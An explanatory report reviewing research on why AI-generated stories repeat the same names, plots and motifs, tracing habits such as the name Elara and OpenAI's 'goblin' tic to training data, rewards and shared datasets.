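The vaguest description, "the protagonist", produced the most varied full names in this table, while "a software developer" produced the same full name every time. One explanation is that a vague description allows several kinds of character, each with its own likely names, while a specific one allows only one kind, and the model gives it the name it most associates with that kind. The amount of repetition also depends on whether one counts full names or first names, since two protagonists chosen at random have a 3% chance of sharing a full name but a 19% chance of sharing a first name.

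Each description has its own favourite name, which fits a narrowed distribution with a different peak for each prompt. It could also fit a general preference for certain names, because people associate names with jobs and places. A novelist who strongly likes the name Kira might still not give it to a plumber. A better test would use descriptions that suit the same names equally well. Voss also asked only for a name, and Claude might choose differently in the middle of a story.

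Real users' requests for fiction are usually much longer than "Write a story". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed about 573,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access and agreed to have their conversations published. About a third of the conversations asked for fiction, and the median opening request in these was 103 words long.

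In these requests, users often specify details that a bare prompt leaves to the model. Nearly half of the requests were for fan fiction, where the characters already have names. One user repeatedly asked for a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington and specified her home city, her parents' names, her school in 1994 and the scarf she buys at a market. A model's habit of naming characters Elara makes little difference to a story like that. Gupta and colleagues criticise researchers, themselves included, for testing models with short, simple prompts unlike these.

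WildChat isn't a fair sample of users, though. About 2% of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and if each user counts once, fiction's share of the collection drops from 34% to 7.1%. A parent's bedtime request to "tell me a story" is probably closer to the prompts in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment than to those of WildChat's heaviest users.

The same logs also contain repetition that comes from the users. Gupta and colleagues grouped nearly identical opening requests and calculated how much of each person's activity consisted of asking for the same thing again. The average was 42% among people with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the most active 2%, and 85% among the ten most active. The most prolific user started the same scene thousands of times over a period of months. In it, a character from the video game *Doki Doki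 Literature Club!* unexpectedly goes into labour at school.

Gupta and colleagues think that many of these people enjoy reading variations on one story, although they acknowledge that some may just have been dissatisfied with the stories they got. Not every repeated story in a chat log reflects what the model does by default, so researchers need to control the prompts to count defaults.

### Elara Voss and Elias Thorne in print

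Some of the names have spread to published books. In 2025 the journalist Max Read found 62 books on Amazon credited to an Elara Voss. They included poetry collections, a dozen word-search books, a travel guide to Kraków, several romances and a book that recommends treating cancer with ivermectin, a drug against parasites. Hundreds more self-published books had a character with that name. The character is typically a physicist close to a discovery, isolated and troubled by what she is learning.

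Read's best evidence that the name Elara Voss comes from chat models is that it doesn't appear in earlier records. He found no person with that name in US public records and no character with it in any book published before 2023. The earliest example he found online was an August 2023 character sketch by an account devoted to AI storytelling. Within about a year, the name and variants such as Elena Voss and Elias Vance were so common that some writing apps included instructions to avoid them.

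Software engineer Daniel May noticed that Google searches for a later name, Elias Thorne, began only in late 2025 and rose sharply in early 2026. He also found Thorne credited as the author of cancer handbooks, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), an article for the technology site 404 Media, gives more examples. Thorne is an archaeologist in a fantasy series, the credited artist on albums of birdsong on Amazon, and an 83-year-old sergeant major in a YouTube video. On one website, his wife shot him at his snake museum. On another, he was the richest man in Ohio and died with twelve dollars in his pocket. The online bookseller ThriftBooks has an author page, *Elias Thorne*, that lists works on Gnosticism and the Eleusinian mysteries alongside a comic western.

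It's very unlikely that one person wrote all of these, and the simplest explanation is that people published what a chatbot gave them without changing the name. The examples can't show how often models produce the name. FlowingData (2026) summarises research by two business school professors who found that the number of e-books published on Amazon each month rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon disputes that growth but hasn't released its own figures. The 62 books are very few compared with these totals. Searches are an even less direct measure because they count people who were curious about the name, some of whom may have seen it in an article about chatbots.

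Elara has become popular with parents. VICE repeated a claim that it is AI's favourite baby name and reported that Namerology, a site about naming trends, had made it the Name of the Year for 2025. If chat models do recommend Elara for babies as well as for physicists in stories, the name would be recurring across different kinds of request, as we would expect if the models had a taste for it. But the claim VICE repeated is based on talk about names, not on a count. Appellation Mountain (2025), a blog about baby names, points out that Elara was already rising among real births and had come close to the US top 1,000. People evidently like the name too, so chatbots can't account for all of its spread among babies.

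Read predicted that Elara Voss would almost certainly disappear with the next generation of models, because companies that sell models as writing software wouldn't want such an obvious tell. But her first name is still common in the 2026 counts. Elara appears in 13.1% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories and is the most common name in the English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, where 18% of the characters have it.

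The forecast holds up better for models from some of the largest companies. Elara is rare in the bare-prompt stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini often uses Elias instead, though, and Elara was still its second most common name in the pictogram stories. Nobody ran the same prompts on these companies' earlier models, so we can't tell how far the name has declined. Genre also matters, because Read's Elara is a physicist in science fiction, and a model that responds to "Write a story" with a story about a lighthouse is less likely to include a physicist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still suggested the name Elara for six of Voss's 100 protagonists, three of whom had the surname Voss.

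## How similar the plots are

Repeated plots are harder to count than repeated names, which a program can find by matching letters. Two stories can describe the same event in different words and at different points in the plot. Someone also has to decide how much detail matters. If a policeman gives directions in both stories but says "left" in one and "right" in the other, that could count as one event or two. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) asked four people whether 20 pairs of plot segments matched. Agreement among the four was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

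Researchers measure plot similarity in three main ways. They check whether an event from one story appears in other continuations of the same opening, they describe each story by its answers to a fixed list of questions (such as whether it has flashbacks), or they compare embeddings. Comparing embeddings takes the least computation but is the crudest method. On the 20 pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.50 with the judges' average, while GPT-4's answers when asked whether the events matched had a correlation of 0.85. With so few pairs, both figures are rough.

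### Events that recur after the same opening

Xu and colleagues begin with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The researchers had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question, and none of the continuations resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, and a bakery serves as a landmark in 16. Two random continuations therefore share one of those two directions about 28% of the time.

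To measure this in whole stories, they cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, they had a model write 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then judged whether each later event in the original story also appeared in these continuations. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations written after segment $j$ that contain the event in segment $i$, the event's uniqueness score is

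$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}}$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.9, an event counts as less unique if the model already produces it after a short opening. An event that appears in one of 20 continuations at every cut scores 3.0, while one that never appears scores 13.8 in the paper's example, which replaces a share of zero with one in a million. The score therefore depends heavily on whether an event has any match. Scoring a 500-word story takes 910 model calls and costs about $7, so scoring 20,000 stories, as many as Hamilton and Mimno searched for names, would cost about $140,000.

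Xu and colleagues took 50 human stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023, and had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 70B write versions from the same prompts or opening sentences. The human stories scored much higher in both sets. The two models' stories also shared events. When GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-3 wrote the continuations for 40 of LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the episode summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. Human stories scored more than six points higher than LLaMA-3's. Because the overlap spans both models, it can't come from a habit peculiar to one of them, though similar training data could explain it.

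The scores also fell sharply after a surprising event more often in the models' stories. Xu and colleagues traced this to rushed pacing, where a model introduces something unusual and then resolves it abruptly or drops it.

However, Xu and colleagues compared each human story with continuations by a model, not with continuations by other people. The high scores therefore show that the models seldom reproduce what a person wrote, but not that people seldom repeat each other. The sampling settings may also have widened the difference, because a top-p threshold of only 0.5 makes the continuations more alike than the model's ordinary output and less likely to include an unusual human idea.

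### A homecoming and a festival

The plot that recurs is easiest to see in a much larger set of stories by one model. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for a "1500 word potential American story", then did the same for 235 other nationalities. (Without the word "potential", the model often summarised existing novels.) They generated 50 stories for each nationality, or 11,800 in all. Most of the American and Norwegian stories follow the same sequence:

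| Event | American stories | Norwegian stories |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A woman comes back to her small hometown after stressful years in the city | A young woman lives in a village by a fjord or mountain, or has just come back to it |
| Discovery | A childhood friend or elderly neighbour tells her that something is wrong | A grandmother's tale, an old map or a diary leads her into the forest, where she meets a guardian spirit |
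| Threat | People are leaving or forgetting their history, there is a drought, or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings | Villagers, outsiders, developers or extreme weather have upset the balance with nature |
| Remedy | She organises a community event | She organises the community or comes to terms with herself |
| Ending | The town revives, and she stays as an artist, writer or organiser | The village becomes a model of sustainability, unity or courage |

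The nationality changes the scenery much more than the plot. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the protagonist teaches them the steps and holds a festival. Even in Palestinian and Israeli stories, neighbours usually settle their differences through a festival, a community artwork or stories about their heritage. Some Indian stories differ because the protagonist sets out to leave the village for an education, but in many of these she returns too.

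Titles also recur. Fourteen of the 50 American stories are called "The Last Train Home", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines".

Rettberg and Wigers found the template by reading the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli sets closely and sampling many others, where they found little new after the first ten stories. The shared plot is clear in the sets they describe, but they don't report how many of the 11,800 stories follow it.

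They also had no human stories written to the same prompt. They compare the American plot with Hallmark's television films, which are also formulaic. The *New York Times* analysed 424 of these films and found that the protagonist returns to her small hometown in 40% of them. The main difference is that GPT-4o mini leaves out the romance. They found almost the opposite of the Norwegian plot in the best-known Norwegian folktales, whose hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. This suggests that the Norwegian stories are American ones in a Norwegian setting, though a folktale hero is an odd standard for a modern short story.

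Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity between plots across 236 nationalities. Every prompt asked for a story typical of a nation, which invites heritage and tradition. Testing whether the similarity reflects a stable preference instead requires prompts about many different subjects.

### Narrative habits in longer stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) used 10,272 such prompts, each a premise that a model worked out from a published short story in an anthology. Five models then wrote stories from these premises: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the set contained about 61,600 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

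Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story, including its own, covering plot, characters, use of time and so on. Its answers agreed well with those of two human readers, who checked 240 of them (an average agreement of 0.84, again with 1 as complete agreement). The models' stories differ from the published ones in several ways:

| Feature | Models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
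| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

The typical model story follows a single line of events, mostly in order. The protagonist resolves it by making a choice, and often by accepting something, and the narrator then explains what it meant. Human authors more often jump back and forth in time and leave the ending ambiguous. The stories also differ by model. Claude's escalate the least, 64% of GPT's use gossip to move the plot, and 88% of Gemini's have bleak and oppressive settings.

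These tendencies appear across thousands of unrelated premises, so they are hard to explain by each prompt having its own most likely story. But they are broad, since a story without subplots can be about almost anything. More than half of the human stories have no subplots either.

The list of questions also exaggerates the contrast. Russell and colleagues made the list by having a model compare different writers' versions of 100 premises and propose features that told the writers apart, so it will contain more differences than a random set of questions about fiction would. The differences are still large enough for a program to separate human from model stories using only the answers about narrative, not style. The program scored 93.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

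Russell and colleagues turned the stories into coordinates and measured how far each one lies from the average of all stories by the same source. The mean distance was 33.2 for the human stories and 27.4 for the models', so the human stories were about a fifth more spread out. This gap is modest, given that the human set combines many authors and each model is a single source. The average stories of two different models were only 4.3 apart, so switching between these models changes the typical story much less than changing the premise does.

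### What a similarity of 0.8 means

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models, though it uses mostly short texts instead of stories. The researchers gave more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and measured how similar the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

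The average similarity of a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers matched word for word. For example, two Qwen models produced the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Random pairs are a weak standard because they usually answer different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a stricter standard in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Using answers from 43 of the original models, they compared pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to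 a thief.

A similarity of 0.8 is not enough to show that two answers share an idea. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each answer, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When a program instead grouped the answers by their embeddings, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the score comes from answering the same question in the same language, with a similar length and tone.

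Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, though the ratio is approximate because the 61.2% seems to come from a chart of averages for each request, not of individual pairs.

Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence of repetition. Jiang and colleagues had reported that when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found only one dominant idea. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers from the 43 original models, and weaving in 3.3%. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, the river appeared in 80.5%. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two picked at random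 would both use it at least 72% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, which has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site, but they suspected most submissions came from language models and discarded the results.

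### Whether models have grown more alike since 2023

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model answered each prompt once. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance (one minus cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models.

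| Prompts | Distance in the earliest group | Distance in the latest group | Average change per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task, 10 objects | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Open-ended requests, 100 | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

From the start to the end of the period, the fitted distance falls by about 0.11 (roughly 22%) for the unusual uses and 0.013 (roughly 4%) for the open-ended requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each of which used one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The direction therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual models, but the repetitions don't show whether other prompts would give the same result.

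Part of the decline could have other causes. Each group covers three months in which companies released models, and these months were further apart in the early years, so models in an early group could differ more in age. That might make their answers less alike. For the unusual uses, Patel and colleagues also turned each model's whole list into a single embedding, so a shared change in layout or length could look like a convergence of ideas.

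The small change for ordinary requests fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found within single models. Their mostly newer models had an average similarity of 0.805 on metaphor prompts, about the same as Jiang and colleagues' older models on other requests. Newer models evidently still have the problem, but only one test, with ten objects, suggests that it has become much worse. Neither set of prompts tests how similar plots are.

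### How much the prompt and the length explain

Two writers who get the same premise will write similar stories partly because they are following it. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in the *StoryScope* collection by comparing two models' stories from the same premise with their stories from different but similar premises, using 213 of the narrative features. Stories from the same premise were 41% closer on average. For the 690 premises with a very close match elsewhere in the collection, the figure was 25%.

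Both figures would be zero if the models told the same plot whatever the premise, so much of the similarity between their stories must depend on the prompt. Even the remaining 25% may not be a habit of the models, since two premises about the same subject can still require different events. Sedaghat Payam left out the human stories, so his analysis can't show whether people given the same premise would write stories as similar as the models' are.

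Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that certain prompts leave people, as well as models, fewer natural ways to continue a story. Prompts that led to low uniqueness scores for a model's stories also tended to do so for human stories, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for LLaMA-3. The human stories still scored much higher overall on the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the whole difference. The size of that difference is uncertain because the score is biased towards human stories.

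The effect of length is harder to assess, because none of these studies asked for the same story at several lengths. A 1,500-word story has little room for more than one problem and its solution, which may partly explain why so many of GPT-4o mini's plots end with a festival. But *StoryScope* found single-track plots in much longer stories. Claude and GPT wrote more than 6,600 words on average, slightly more than the human authors. The other three models wrote only about 3,000, which could account for some of the missing subplots. Still, the program that separated human from model stories did equally well when Russell and colleagues tested it on stories of matching length.

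A short prompt also can't explain why a model repeats details that the prompt leaves open. Most people continuing Kafka's story would probably have the policeman give directions, since the man has just asked for them. But nothing in the opening makes the second left more suitable than the second right, and GPT-4 still wrote the second left almost three times as often.

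## Tracing repeated words to training data and rewards

The simplest explanation for the many lighthouses would be that they were common in the training data. Checking this requires public training data, which only Olmo 3 7B Think has among the four models in Hamilton and Mimno's count. For commercial models, outsiders depend on what the company reveals. OpenAI revealed an unusual amount in April 2026, when it explained why its models had begun to mention goblins.

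### Elias and Elara in Olmo 3's training data

Hamilton and Mimno searched for their core words in samples of the web text that Olmo 3 learned from before post-training, and in the post-training data. To identify fiction, they had a language model label 200,000 passages and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

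| Word | Four models' stories | Olmo's own stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| conductor | 96 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

The fairest comparison is between Olmo's own stories and the stories in its post-training data. Elias is 46 times as common in the pooled stories as in that data, but most of those mentions come from Gemini. In Olmo's stories alone, the name is 17 times as common as in the data. Pooling understates the ratio for Elara, which is 11 for the pooled stories and 61 for Olmo's alone.

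In both comparisons, a word's frequency in the training stories poorly predicts its frequency in the output. "Lighthouse" and "conductor" are about equally common in the post-training stories, but Olmo writes "lighthouse" roughly 2,000 times as often as "conductor".

The names and the lighthouse also seem to have different origins. Elara is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and Elias is 13 times as common, so post-training is a plausible source for both names. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories, and "keeper" is rarer than in web fiction, so an unusual number of lighthouse keepers in post-training can't explain why Olmo wrote about them.

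Olmo's output ranks the three names in the same order as its post-training stories, but with larger gaps. Elara is twice as common as Elias in the stories and seven times as common in the output. Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara in the stories and more than ten times as common in the output. Raising the frequencies in the data to a power of about 2.7, the equivalent of sampling at a temperature of 0.37, would roughly reproduce both gaps. That fits a narrowed distribution, but three names are too few to establish a rule, and the lighthouse clearly doesn't follow the same pattern.

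Core words appear in 3,053 of the post-training stories, just under 4%. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The last figure depends on a single dataset, so it is weak evidence of a steady rise. Nearly all the reinforcement learning stories come from two of the sources that Hamilton and Mimno list. Core words appear in 20.4% of the stories from one source, a set of requests with several constraints each, but in only 1.9% of those from the other, a general mix, which is less than in the SFT data. It is also unclear what counts as a story in the reinforcement learning data, because *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes these data as prompts, and the model writes the answers itself during training.

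The DPO figure is also hard to interpret because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted core words only in the preferred ones. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, an 8.0% share would do little to make the model write about them more.

The overall share of 4% could also mask a much higher share among stories that answer a request as bare as "Write a story". A model learns what to write in response to a particular kind of request, and about three-quarters of the stories derive from WildChat, whose users often name the characters themselves. If only a few hundred of the 78,958 stories answered a bare request, and most of those were about Elara, Olmo would be reproducing its data quite faithfully. Hamilton and Mimno don't break the stories down by type of request, although the data are public.

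The number of stories is uncertain. *Olmo 3* lists 83,054 WildChat requests in the model's SFT data, and Hamilton and Mimno count 59,276 stories derived from WildChat. If the stories came from those requests, 71% of the requests would be for fiction, about twice the share that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat's English conversations. The classifier may have labelled much other text as fiction, since in a test a quarter of the passages it called fiction were something else. The true share of core stories could then be higher than 4%, but even 8% would be far below the share in the models' output.

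Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning favours the safest stories in the data. The main topics of their post-training stories include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and most of the stories are not about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno also found crude humour and adult content in a close reading. Olmo seldom writes such things when asked for a story, so something in its training must discourage them. A story about a lighthouse keeper is unlikely to offend anyone. Consistent with the idea, a safety-training dataset has the highest share of core stories of any source, 22.8%, although it contains only 101 stories. Hamilton and Mimno did not test the idea, and it would explain only part of the pattern, because a story about a farm or a school would be just as safe.

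Removing the 3,053 stories and training Olmo again would be the decisive experiment, but nobody has done it. If the retrained model still used the name Elara, the name would probably have come from pretraining, where it is rare. At 0.4 mentions per million words, its rate in web non-fiction, six trillion tokens of text would contain more than a million mentions. Frequency in the pretraining data may not fully explain the model's choice either. In a preliminary analysis of metaphors, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that frequency didn't predict which answer a model would favour.

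### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts with the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It doesn't give absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

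The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing Nerdy put a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before the conversation, directing the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

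OpenAI suspected the training behind the personalities because mentions of goblins had been rising from one model to the next, although a playful system prompt might produce them without any special training. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

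That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus. The reward also may not have favoured goblins directly. If playful answers score well and happen to contain more goblins, reinforcement learning makes everything in those answers more probable, including the goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. It then tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had risen from 1% to 5%, the share of other answers mentioning them would have risen from about 0.01% to 0.05%. One possible reason is that training raised the logit for "goblin" by a similar amount in every context. Because of the softmax, this would multiply the token's probability by almost the same factor wherever it is rare.

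Mentions of goblins could also spread through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because developers can reuse answers from reinforcement learning as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This reuse creates a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more answers, some of those answers become training examples, and training on them strengthens the habit.

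OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained words for these creatures. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt for Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

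No other published case traces a recurring motif so closely from a reward to a model's habits. OpenAI could see how the reward scored individual answers, how mentions changed during training and which examples went into the next model. But outsiders can't check any of this, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward. Its account also doesn't separate the reward's effect from that of the reused answers.

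Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using a different system prompt in each run. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's under other prompts. When the training prompt described a particular character, goblins appeared in 64% of answers under that prompt but only 0.4% under others. One of these character prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit spread from it about as little as from the rest.

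Earlier training made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued training with a character prompt, the rate under other prompts was 68%. This suggests that a habit learned under a distinctive personality doesn't readily spread to other prompts by itself, and that reusing goblin answers as general training examples would spread it more effectively. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and every example mentioned a goblin. OpenAI saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning, where only some answers mentioned one.

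Most stories need a character name, so when a model becomes more likely to choose Elara, it becomes less likely to choose other names and the distribution of names narrows. An answer about computer code doesn't need a metaphor about goblins or any other creature. OpenAI's figures therefore show that the word "goblin" became more common, but not that one answer displaced many equally good ones.

The goblins also appeared in very different kinds of request, from casual conversation to coding. This looks more like a taste than a name recurring across requests for fiction does. But OpenAI didn't report whether its models also preferred goblin metaphors when judging other people's writing. Nobody has identified a reward that favours the names Elara or Elias.

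### Why rival companies' models share defaults

Only OpenAI used the Nerdy reward, and a reward used by one company can't explain a habit found in several companies' models. In Hamilton and Mimno's counts, lighthouses recur across the models, but the most common character names mostly differ from one model to another.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found the same with invented experts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and a series of Claude and GPT models 30 prompts each. Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds. The GPT models favoured Elara Voss, which appeared in 23% of answers from the version that used it most. When the prompt asked for two experts, some names recurred as pairs. Elena Vasquez appeared with Marcus Chen in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of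 Gemini's.

These favourites can change within months. The name Elena Vasquez fell from 66% in Claude Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, which came out less than five months later. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression, but their evidence is the decline itself, and a change in training data could also have caused it.

*Antislop* (2025) reports that models from the same company's family overuse more similar words than models from different families. It also found that the name Elara appeared 85,513 times as often in fiction by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text, though the ratio is that large mainly because the name is so rare in human writing.

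Common web text is one possible source of the shared habits. Read argues that the largest models all learn from practically the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data among the likely causes of similar answers, along with similar training objectives and tuning procedures. Lighthouses are rare on the web, but a rare word can still be a likely continuation of a particular opening. Most web text changes slowly, though, so it can't easily explain why Claude's usual name for an expert changed from Elena Rodriguez to Elena Vasquez. Nor can shared text easily explain why GPT-5.4 Mini tends to use Mara while Gemini tends to use Elias.

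Read also relays a more specific theory, that the name Elara Voss comes from text about video games. *World of Warcraft* has a character called Lilian Voss, *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has one called Elara Dorne, and both games are widely written about online. People who examined Gemma's internal workings found a link between character names and a component associated with text about *World of Warcraft*. The theory is still a conjecture. The link shows that invented names and the game are connected inside Gemma, but it doesn't show that this name came from the game, and no one has tested whether a model trained without the game text would still produce Elara Voss.

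Brzozowski and Chung discuss a similar theory about Aris Thorne. The blogger Guillaume Laforge counted 204 mentions of "Dr. Thorne" in 26 book descriptions from public science-fiction datasets. That might account for the surname, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that it doesn't explain why Gemini almost always pairs it with Aris.

Companies could also be tuning their models on the same datasets. Hamilton and Mimno write that the core words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, although they could examine only Olmo's. Olmo's SFT data draw on WildChat, the public collections OpenAssistant and Aya, and data from Nvidia. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they use the same collections. Shared examples should also pass on names at least as easily as settings, but Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the lighthouse setting without the names.

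There is firm evidence that some open models were trained on other models' output. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the answers to the WildChat requests in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the answers to requests that test precise instruction-following. Other companies' chat models therefore probably wrote most of the post-training stories in which Hamilton and Mimno looked for the name Elara. Olmo may have learned the name from R1, whose training data are not public.

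Brzozowski and Chung describe a name that evidently passed from one model to others through training data. In earlier work, their group examined models fine-tuned on text generated by Claude Sonnet. The name Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing across five unrelated subjects because Claude had used her as its standard expert in the training text.

Names can also pass from model to model through the web without any developer choosing to copy them. On Zenodo, an archive for research papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 fake papers from two journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, named on 77 of them. Anyone who collects web text for training now risks collecting names that chat models invented. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data may cause similar answers, but note that the companies' secrecy leaves the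 exact causes unclear.

Copying explains how a default spreads, but not where the first model got it. If the largest companies had copied heavily from one another, their models should share more names than they do.

Similar raters would fit that pattern better. If the people and reward models that judge answers at every company give high scores to gentle, self-contained stories with a wise central figure, training would push every model towards stories like the one about the lighthouse keeper. His name would affect the score much less, so it could depend on chance differences in each company's data. This is an inference from which habits the models share, since no published study has compared how different companies' raters or reward models score lighthouse stories.

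The explanations can all be partly true, and they probably apply to different habits. Olmo's use of the name Elara most likely came at least in part from other chat models' answers. The lighthouse recurs in different companies' models and is almost as rare in Olmo's post-training stories as in novels, so it more likely comes from associations in common web text that similar preferences then strengthened.

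## At which stage of training the variety is lost

Most of the narrowing should happen during supervised fine-tuning if chat models copy their favourites from other chat models' answers, and more of it should happen during preference tuning if raters' preferences are responsible. The timing could also help show whether post-training creates a favourite or strengthens one the base model already had.

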